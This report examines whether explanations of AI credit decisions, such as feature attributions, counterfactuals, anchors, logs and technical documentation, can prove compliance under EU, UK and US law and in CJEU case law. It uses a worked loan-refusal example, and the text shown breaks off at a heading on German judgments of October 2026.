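# Whether explanations of AI decisions can serve as evidence of legal compliance

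## The claim that an explanation can prove compliance

Banks and public authorities use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan or a benefit. The law attaches duties to such decisions, such as giving reasons for a refusal or keeping a human in charge. To show they have met these duties, organisations often offer an explanation of what the system did. The techniques for producing one come from explainable AI (XAI), a branch of computer science. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, observe that XAI researchers usually think of an explanation as a technical account of an algorithm, while in law explanations are tools for accountability, human control and the protection of rights.

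For example, a lender might use a model that approves applicants only if they earn at least €30,000 a year and have spent at least two years in their current job. The lender's records list one applicant's income as €28,000 and time in the job as one year, so the model outputs a refusal. Few real credit models are this simple, but in this example anyone can check an explanation against the whole rule.

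Several parties may want an explanation of the refusal. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the software company that developed the model and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the lender, which uses the model under its own authority, is the deployer. A lender that built the model in-house would be both. The applicant is the affected person. A regulator, such as a financial supervisor or the national authority that polices AI products, may investigate how the lender makes its decisions, and a court may have to settle a dispute about a particular decision.

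### What the lender can show for the refusal

An explanation artefact is anything someone produces to account for an AI system's behaviour, from a list of reasons to a technical file. The lender can choose from several.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a variant that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the details to those of the refused one, step by step and in every possible order, then averages the change that each switch causes. Suppose the approved applicant earns €40,000 and has five years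 in the job, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If income switches first, the result falls from 1 to 0, and the later switch in job tenure changes nothing. If tenure switches first, tenure causes the whole fall. Averaging over the two orders gives

contribution of income = ½(0 − 1) + ½(0 − 0) = −½

and the same for tenure. In words: "Income and time in job each lowered your result by 0.5." Neither threshold appears in that sentence.

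LIME, the other widely used attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Its chart shows the weights in that formula. The chart therefore describes an approximation of the model, as the essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* stresses, and doesn't show how far the two differ. For the refused applicant, it might read: "Low income and short time in job both counted against you." But if the copies varied income by no more than €1,000 and time in job by no more than six months, the model would refuse them all, the fitted line would be flat, and neither feature would seem to matter.

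A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision: "With an income of €30,000 and two years in your job, you would have got the loan." It has to include both changes because neither alone would reverse the refusal. An anchor is a short if-then rule whose condition is enough, or almost always enough, to determine the outcome. One anchor for this applicant is "If income is below €30,000, the application fails, whatever its other details." Another is "If the applicant has been in their job for less than two years, the application fails, whatever its other details." The method searches for rules randomly, so it could return either one.

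Logs are running records of what the system did and what people did with its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists what to record: the data, the model version, the output for each input and the human operator's decision. An entry for the applicant might read: "Model version 3; income 28,000; tenure 1; output: refuse; loan officer: confirmed." In technical documentation, the provider describes how it designed and tested the system. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, the documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", a phrase that *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) quotes from the Act's annex. The documentation does not mention the applicant, but it states the rule that decides the application: "The system refuses anyone with an income below €30,000 or less than two years in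 the current job."

That line is a global explanation of how the system decides in general. The attributions, the counterfactual and the log entry are local explanations, each accounting for one decision. An anchor also starts from one decision, but it holds for everyone its rule covers. The choice between local and global explanations has legal consequences. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) argues that a refused applicant needs at least a local explanation, while a dispute about whether an AI product is safe concerns the whole model and may call for a global one.

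The lender's two-condition rule is also a model that a person can read directly. Few kinds of machine-learning model have that property. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists linear models, decision trees, rule lists and decision sets. With a large neural network, the provider has to apply a separate method after building the model, commonly SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals or anchors, to produce a post-hoc explanation. That explanation may be right, but according to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018), the person who receives it may be unable to distinguish it from one that comes from the decision process itself.

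### Explanations as duties and explanations as proof

Sometimes the law requires the explanation itself. In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. A lender that sends no notice breaks the law even if nothing was wrong with the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues note that the official interpretation of the rules also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". EU law contains comparable rights to an explanation.

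Often, however, the duty is to do something other than explain, and the explanation is evidence that the organisation fulfilled it. If the lender must keep a loan officer in a position to overrule the model, the log entry with the officer's confirmation is evidence about human oversight. If a regulator suspects sex discrimination, the lender might produce an attribution chart in which sex does not feature. The lender may have had no duty to give anyone that chart, but uses it as part of its defence.

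Fresz and colleagues work through a case of this sort from company law. Germany's Federal Supreme Court held in its 2011 ISION judgment that company directors who rely on an outside expert must carefully check whether the advice is plausible. If the company later suffers a loss, the directors have to prove that they took proper care. German legal scholars widely agree that the same requirements should govern advice from a machine-learning model, but they agree much less on how anyone could check the plausibility of advice from a model that nobody can interpret. An explanation could make the check possible and, if kept on file, help show that it took place. Fresz and colleagues therefore want explanations that directors can store, and they advise directors to write down how they interpreted any ambiguous explanation at the time.

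Records can matter even when they don't change how the system behaves. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports on AI agents that selected contacts and sent emails for a small licensed firm. In one case, an agent assembled and then discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only record was a transcript that nobody had kept. Adding a component that logged the agent's actions changed none of the measured outcomes, but it gave the firm records it could show a regulator, including of the times the agent was pressured and refused.

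Some developers go further and treat the output of an explanation method as the required proof. The documentation of calibrated_explanations, a software library, describes a rule in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive under which a product is presumed defective if its provider cannot disclose technical documentation. The library's developers write that its explanation records "constitute that documentation". *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cautions that although attribution charts in a technical file "look like evidence of compliance", their value as evidence goes unexamined until someone documents the method's assumptions and the conditions under which it is reliable.

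### The argument for three conditions

The following account of what would turn an explanation into evidence combines ideas from legal and XAI scholars.

1. The law requires explanations as means to oversight, contestation and audit.
2. An account that misstates the system's behaviour cannot serve those ends.
3. An account that its recipient cannot use cannot serve them either.
4. Nor can an account that is silent on the facts on which the duty turns.
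5. Therefore an explanation artefact counts as evidence only for a named duty, and only if it is accurate about the system, usable by its recipient and relevant to that duty.

The ends in the first premise serve different people. Oversight lets someone in charge watch the system and overrule it. Contestation lets the affected person challenge a decision as wrong or unlawful and seek its reversal. Audit lets an outsider check the system against a standard. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, likewise reads the AI Act as treating explainability as a means to people's well-being, not an aim in itself. *The explanation dialogues*, a study of what experts require from explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, treats an explanation as a prerequisite for the right to contest an automated decision.

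*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) surveys the places where the law demands reasons and finds a longer list of functions for them. Having to give reasons can improve the decision-maker's decisions, acknowledge the other person as someone capable of judging for themselves, and lend authority to the whole institution. Someone who thinks the applicant deserves reasons simply as a matter of respect will find the first premise too narrow. The paper also gives grounds for caution, concluding that XAI is much better at winning trust in a system than at helping the person affected by its decisions.

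The second premise is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly represents how the system produced its output. Suppose the refusal letter gave an unpaid phone bill as the reason, though the model never used it. The applicant would dispute the wrong fact, the loan officer would review it, and an auditor would conclude that the model relied on payment history. Sovrano and colleagues point out that an explanation is still faithful if it correctly reveals that a model discriminates. Faithfulness matters for US refusal notices because they are partly meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors state their grounds. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notices lose this effect if a creditor can give an innocuous reason instead of the real one.

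Other uses of explanations are less demanding than compliance. If a service robot takes an odd route and its owner asks why, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story will do, and may even be better than the truth if the owner finds it easier to understand. For compliance, they insist on the true reason. Many different explanations will fit a single decision, so the fit alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

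An explanation can also be accurate without being useful. A printout of every weight and activation in a neural network would be entirely faithful, but for all but trivial problems nobody could understand it. The third premise therefore requires audience fit, the degree to which the intended recipient can understand an explanation and act on it for the relevant legal purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with recognizing that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation for someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object. Whether an explanation is usable depends on the reader. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change before applying again, with a data scientist who is debugging the model behind the refusal.

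It also varies with the purpose, even for one reader. Suppose the lender gives the applicant only the anchor about income. The applicant gets a raise to €31,000, reapplies six months later and is refused again, because eighteen months in the job is still short of two years. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) deals with refusals of this kind, in which several independent grounds apply and fixing one does not change the decision. The explanation was true and easy to follow, but it failed as a guide to recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. It might have worked well for contesting the decision, because an applicant who already earned €31,000 could infer from it that the lender had the wrong figure, and send in payslips.

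The fourth premise requires a legal link between the content of an explanation and the facts on which a particular duty or right depends. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, which means showing that it met the applicable legal requirements. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives an example similar to the loan case. An applicant learns that they were refused because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. That may satisfy a duty to explain, but it does little to help the applicant show that the decision was incorrect.

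In the running example, suppose somebody complains that the two-year rule disadvantages women who have recently returned to employment after having children. The complaint depends on approval rates for women and men, and on whether time in the job predicts repayment well enough to justify a difference. An accurate statement that the applicant had one year in the job is not evidence about either. The attribution chart, in which sex does not appear, is not evidence about them either, because the alleged disadvantage arises through job tenure.

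This is why the conclusion refers to a named duty. The sentence about income may be good evidence in a dispute over whether the lender held accurate data and still be no evidence that a loan officer reviewed the refusal. On this argument, the question of whether an explanation is "compliant" is incomplete unless it names the duty.

An artefact that fails any of the three conditions is not evidence that the lender met the duty. Satisfying all three may still not be sufficient. Even an accurate, usable and relevant log comes from the lender, which has the most to gain from it, so a regulator may want to examine the system before relying on the log.

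## What the law requires to be explained, to whom and why

The first premise of that argument was that the law requires explanations as a means to oversight, contestation and audit. No statute imposes this requirement in general. Instead, several laws impose separate duties, which differ in who has to explain, who receives the explanation, when it is due, and whether it concerns one decision or the whole system. In the EU alone, a refused loan applicant might rely on any of three laws, and the lender and its software supplier owe further explanations to people other than the applicant.

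### Data protection law and the refused applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan example this is the lender, even if it bought the model from a software company. Article 22 prohibits an organisation from making a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as a credit refusal does. The lender is exempt if it needs the automated decision to enter into a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises the practice, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer safeguards that let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, state their own point of view, and contest the refusal.

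That list does not include an explanation. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions one, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles. The duty to inform comes from Article 15(1)(h). Anyone can ask the lender whether it makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to provide the same information around the time it obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain. Under Article 12, the lender must be concise and intelligible, use plain language, and normally answer a request within a month.

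Suppose the applicant asks the lender to explain the refusal. A general answer would be that the model compares income and time in the job with fixed minimums. An individual answer would add that the lender's records list an income of €28,000 and one year in the job. Scholars have argued for years over whether Article 15 of the GDPR requires the individual answer. Fresz and colleagues think it does, because EU courts interpret a rule in light of its objectives, and the GDPR aims to let people exercise their rights effectively, including the right to contest the decision. An applicant who has only the general answer cannot tell whether the lender had the wrong income on file.

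This is an example of the first premise, that an explanation's purpose determines what it has to contain. Recital 63 adds another purpose, which is to let people verify that the processing of their data is lawful. That is closer to auditing the processing than to contesting a decision, although the auditor is one person without access to the model.

### "Solely" and "involves"

Everything above depends on the decision being "solely" automated. A lender cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a loan officer who just clicks "confirm". *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators expect the officer to look at all the relevant data and to be both qualified and entitled to overturn the result. The EU's highest court has also held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if the officer really decides, Article 22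 no longer applies, and the right to information about the logic becomes doubtful too. Article 15 grants that right "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so it could cover other decisions, but Evans and colleagues knew of no case that had extended it to them.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, closes this exit for most consumer loans. As Regulation Tomorrow (2023) set out when the directive appeared in the Official Journal, member states had until 20 November 2025 to write it into national law and had to start applying the new rules on 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then request human intervention, which has three parts:

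- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- the opportunity to give the lender their own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

So the directive explicitly mentions the explanation, whereas readers have to infer it from Article 22(3) of the GDPR. It also lists the explanation with the review, for which the consumer is likely to need that explanation.

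The choice of verb matters because the loan officer's role in the decision can vary. The model might reject the application and send the letter without the officer seeing it. The officer might glance at each output and confirm it. Or the officer might study the payslips, treat the output as one consideration among several, and sometimes overrule it. The GDPR rights cover the first case and almost certainly the second, but not the third. The directive covers all three. Read literally, it even covers a lender whose software only calculates the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and leaves the rest to the officer.

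A log of the officer's work therefore has a different value under each law. Under the GDPR, proof that the officer made up their own mind can end the lender's duty to explain the logic. Under the directive, the lender must still explain the logic and must also explain how far the model's output affected the officer's decision.

### Duties under the AI Act before anyone is refused

Evans and colleagues describe much of the AI Act as product-safety law. Most of its explanation duties therefore fall on the provider and concern the system as a whole. Articles 11 to 14 apply only to high-risk systems, such as the lender's credit model.

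Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it puts the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities what they need to check this, so the law treats this form of explanation as proof of compliance. It is written for experts and does not explain decisions about individual applicants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a 2026 amendment simplifies these documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

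Under Article 12, the provider must build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The records are meant to make the system traceable, so that people can find out when it became risky or changed substantially, and monitor how it runs. The article gives the applicant no right to see the records.

Article 13 requires the provider to enable the deployer, here the lender, to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations. Fresz and colleagues object that the Act leaves open what counts as "sufficiently" transparent, and Evans and colleagues found it equally unclear what information a provider must supply to help explain an output. This matters because the lender will have to give applicants explanations even if it did not build the model, and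 it may have only the provider's information to pass on.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the loan officer overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, resist over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the lender to assign this task to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The explanation here serves oversight, one of the ends in the first premise, so the officer needs it in time to stop a refusal from going out.

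### Article 86 and the explanation owed to the affected person

Article 86 of the Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation. The deployer must explain, clearly and meaningfully, what role the system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Recital 171, the purpose of the explanation is to give people a basis for exercising their rights.

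The duty to explain falls on the deployer because, as Evans and colleagues point out, only the deployer knows what part the output played in the decision. The duty applies even if the decision was not solely automated. A provider can sometimes argue that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions, but this exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, including credit scoring systems.

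Commentators disagree somewhat about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. Evans and colleagues call the two rights very similar. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article devoted to comparing them, concludes that Article 86 gives complementary protection despite the resemblance. The loan example supports that view. The "logic involved", which the GDPR covers, is that the model refuses anyone who falls below either minimum. The system's "role", which Article 86 covers, is to give its output to a loan officer who, say, confirmed it without opening the file. An applicant who wants to complain that nobody reviewed the application needs to know about that role, and knowing the two minimums won't help.

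Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. For consumer credit, the obvious other law is Article 18(8) of the directive, so a refused consumer would normally ask for an explanation under the national rules that implement the directive. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the directive's rules still need the GDPR and the AI Act to complement them. Article 86 might add something when a refusal rests partly on grounds other than creditworthiness, because the directive promises an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment and its effects on the decision. Suppose the lender refused partly because of the model's output and partly because it had reached an internal cap on loans to people in the applicant's line of work. The cap is not an assessment of the applicant's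 creditworthiness, but it is a main element of the decision. The applicant can still ask about the cap under Article 86 if Article 86(3) removes only what the directive duplicates, but not if the directive displaces Article 86 for consumer credit altogether. The phrase "to the extent" favours the first reading.

Article 86 matters more for credit that the directive does not cover, which includes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. When a loan officer refuses a homebuyer's mortgage application on the basis of a credit model, the homebuyer has no right to an explanation under the directive. If the officer was really involved in the decision, the homebuyer has no secure claim to one under the GDPR either.

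### When the AI Act's duties apply

Articles 11 to 14 do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to supervise and certify AI systems.

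The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The consolidated timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the default for every provision without its own date, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. It may have had no practical effect so far. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new cut-off, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model now in use predates the cut-off of 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore means that Article 86 applies to no credit model until then, and a lender that does not significantly change its present model could remain exempt from these duties for longer. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems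 intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For now, a lender's "Article 11 documentation" shows a regulator that the lender is preparing for a future duty. Its current duties come from the GDPR and, since 20 November 2026, from the national law that implements the credit directive.

### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22C has been in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles lift the general prohibition on solely automated decisions, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records. For every significant decision of this kind, the controller must still have safeguards that give the affected person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and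 contest the outcome.

The UK rules still apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement. A British lender can therefore still avoid them by involving a person meaningfully in the decision, an option the credit directive removes in the EU. However, Article 22C lists information about the decision among the safeguards, which Article 22(3) of the EU version does not. The UK regulator's 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, also covers decisions in which people take a meaningful part. Evans and colleagues summarise it as saying that organisations should explain both the specific result and the process behind it, and in most cases should concentrate on the reasons for the output and on who is responsible for it.

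The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, known as Regulation B, require American creditors to send a notice when they refuse credit, regardless of how far the decision was automated. The notice is normally due within 30 days of a complete application, and it must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. "You did not reach the required score" is not enough. "Income" and "length of employment" can be, because the official commentary does not require the creditor to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Compared with EU law, the duty is stricter about naming the actual grounds but less demanding about explaining how they led to the refusal.

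The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form when that was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. But the circulars only interpreted the duty to give reasons, which the statute and Regulation B still impose.

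The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a creditor use its federal refusal notice to satisfy the state's disclosure rules, provided the notice contains everything the state requires. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It replaces an earlier, broader AI law and covers decisions from 1 January 2027, although the firm noted that a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

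The Colorado law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about credit, housing, work or another listed service, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must give notice of the system before using it. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how the person can find out more, correct wrong data and ask for human review. If the person asks for more, the deployer must provide the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

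The bill requires the human reviewer to have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output" and not to simply default to that output. It does not expressly require that the person affected by the decision be told those factors. The two receive different explanations because the affected person needs to know that a review is available, while the reviewer has to carry it out. A refused borrower will usually learn the reasons anyway from the federal notice.

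Oversight, contestation and audit, the purposes in the first premise, don't quite cover why these notices are required. The US refusal notice exists partly to deter discrimination and to teach applicants about their credit standing, and a notice given before the decision does little more than make people aware of the system. Colorado's law also limits what compliance proves. Deployers must keep records for three years to demonstrate compliance, but complying with this law is no defence to a breach of any other, so a lender whose notices were all in order would still have to answer a discrimination claim on its merits.

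### Three areas of law, three different explanations

If the purpose of a legal duty to explain determines what the explanation must contain, the same model may need different explanations under different laws. Fresz and colleagues examine three areas of European and German law. They list 17 properties that an explanation or the process of producing it may have, such as correctness (called faithfulness in this report), completeness and compactness. For each area, they define what an explanation has to do and derive the properties it needs from that.

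In company law, German directors must check that outside advice is plausible before relying on it. Some legal scholars think directors can do this without an explanation, by comparing the model's advice with their own market knowledge and experience, just as they would not inspect a human expert's thought processes. Fresz and colleagues reply that directors must examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions that a layperson could recognise, which they cannot do if they see only a recommendation. They conclude that the director needs a faithful explanation of the individual decision, in terms a layperson can follow. It should come with an estimate of the model's confidence, because the German rule also requires the adviser to be qualified for the question at hand, and a model that is accurate on average may be unreliable in a particular case.

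For data protection, an explanation should enable the affected person to understand the decision, object to it and see how to obtain a different one. Many of the requirements from the director's case also apply here, since both readers are laypeople. But the person also needs a procedure for objecting to the decision, which Fresz and colleagues would extend to objections against the explanation. Confidence estimates are useful but risky, because outsiders can use them to work out whose data the provider used to train the model. The lender can produce explanations on request rather than prepare one for every customer. Fresz and colleagues consider a counterfactual insufficient on its own, because it shows one change that would have reversed the outcome but very little about how the model reached it. They would add a feature attribution.

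Product safety and product liability concern the whole model, and explanations are used to find defects or, ideally, rule them out. Because the reader is an expert, the explanations need not be consistent or complete. A method that gives a different answer each time would confuse an applicant, but an engineer can run it repeatedly and investigate the results. A method that shows only whether the model uses sex as an input can still expose a defect. Proving that there are no defects is far harder, and Fresz and colleagues think explanations of black-box models are more likely to reveal faults than to guarantee their absence. They recommend a model that people can read directly or, failing that, documentation combined with several explanation methods.

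The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Fresz and colleagues add that a manufacturer can't excuse itself by showing that it was unable to foresee how its model would behave in a particular dangerous situation. Their example of a defect, a discriminatory decision, fits the directive less well, because discrimination triggers liability only if it causes harm such as injury, property damage or lost data.

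All three areas call for faithfulness, which Fresz and colleagues consider one of the hardest demands for current methods to meet. They accept agreement between several methods as a substitute, but concede that methods can agree and still be wrong. They inferred their list of properties from the purpose of each law, and none of the laws contains it. A court that saw the purpose differently would arrive at a different list.

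The table sets out the main duties.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Scope | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 15(1)(h), in the form set by Art. 12 | Controller to affected person | Logic of solely automated decisions; arguably the individual decision too | On request, normally within a month | Checking lawfulness, exercising rights |
| GDPR Art. 22(3) | Controller to affected person | One solely automated decision | After the decision | Human intervention, contestation |
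| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) | Creditor to consumer | One assessment that involves automated processing | On request, since 20 November 2026 | Comment and review |
| AI Act Art. 11 and Annex IV | Provider to authorities | Whole system | Before marketing, with updates; from 2 December 2027 for credit | Audit |
| AI Act Art. 12 | Provider builds in logging for those who monitor the system | Events during operation | Throughout use; same start date | Traceability, monitoring |
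| AI Act Art. 13 | Provider to deployer | Whole system and how to read its outputs | With the system; same start date | Appropriate use |
| AI Act Art. 14 | Provider and deployer to the human overseer | Whole system and single outputs | Before and during use; same start date | Oversight |
| AI Act Art. 86 | Deployer to affected person | One decision | After the decision; formally from 2 August 2026 | Exercising rights |
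| UK GDPR Art. 22C | Controller to affected person | One significant, solely automated decision | After the decision; since 5 February 2026 | Representations, contestation |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | One refusal, automated or not | Normally within 30 days of a complete application | Deterring discrimination, informing applicants |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer to consumer | One adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Within 30 days, for decisions from 1 January 2027 | Correction, human review |
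| German directors' duty of care | Director to the company | One business decision | Check before deciding; proof in a later dispute | Plausibility check |

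## What courts have accepted as an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it doesn't specify what a lender, for example, must tell a refused applicant. Judges and regulators have had to decide that case by case. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Metikoš and Ausloos, examines such cases from across the EU and groups the disputes under scope (when someone has the right), content (what the explanation must contain) and balancing (what happens if the explanation would expose a secret or another person's data). Metikoš and Ausloos argue that the same questions will arise under Article 86 of the AI Act. The paper has no separate category for whether an explanation is true, and the leading judgments give little guidance on how to check.

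### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, collects data on people's loans and payments. It sells banks and shops scores that estimate how likely each person is to pay. A bank refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

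The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The judges held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. They reasoned that if only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

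The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information, but does not settle what the explanation must contain. If the lender in the running example had no model of its own and refused everyone whose bureau score was below 60, the bureau would have made the decision, and the applicant could ask it for the logic behind it. If the loan officer instead treated the score as one of several factors, the applicant might have no such claim against the bureau.

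Proving that a score was decisive can take years. On 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a customer who had first asked a credit bureau for information in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up the customer's score in 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and considered this possibility enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment without considering the quality of the bureau's explanation, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this customer or that the score had influenced it.

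### CK and the phone contract

The case behind the main ruling on what an explanation must contain began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B because CK could not tell from that information how D&B had arrived at her score.

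D&B still gave CK no further information. When she applied to have the ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused because it considered that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to specify what D&B must hand over, asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case.

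The judges began with the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the GDPR, the corresponding word suggests that the information is useful, in others that it is relevant or important, and in English and German it can also mean that the information is intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then concluded that the information is mainly meant to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it, which people cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The judges therefore concluded that Article 15 gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. This settles the old argument over whether a refused applicant can insist on an individual answer. Fresz and colleagues used the same reasoning from purpose.

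According to the judgment, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The court held that an organisation can't just send a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain. So the faithful but unreadable printout of a neural network's weights fails legally as well. The problem hardly arises for the lender's two-condition rule, because the whole rule fits into a sentence.

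The court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation. This is only an example, and the Vienna judges may demand more, such as the feature attribution that Fresz and colleagues would add. The judgment gives no rule for choosing among counterfactuals when many different changes would have reversed a refusal, and a counterfactual may be of limited use as a ground for challenging the decision.

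A small difference in wording affects how much the organisation has to explain. Under the provisional English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand "which" of their data the organisation used, and a list of data types would satisfy that. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". The German text is authoritative because German is the language of the case, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since applied the longer version.

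Of the three conditions for treating an explanation as evidence, the CJEU applied audience fit most directly, since it rejected the formula and the list of steps as unsuitable for the reader. It also made a legal link by deriving what the explanation must contain from the right to contest. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so an explanation of some other procedure would breach Article 15 however clear it was, but the court did not say how to detect such a breach.

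### Trade secrets go to the judge

Austria's data protection act had supported D&B's plea of secrecy by excluding, as a rule, any access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

An organisation that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data. The outcome can be full or partial disclosure, but secrecy should not leave the person with no information at all.

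If the lender wants to hide its two minimums because it fears that applicants will overstate their income, it has to show them to the judge. It can't just cite business secrecy and leave them out of its reply. The judge might order the lender to disclose both figures, or might let it say only that income and time in the job both fell short, if the applicant could contest the refusal on that basis.

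### The German judgments of October 2026

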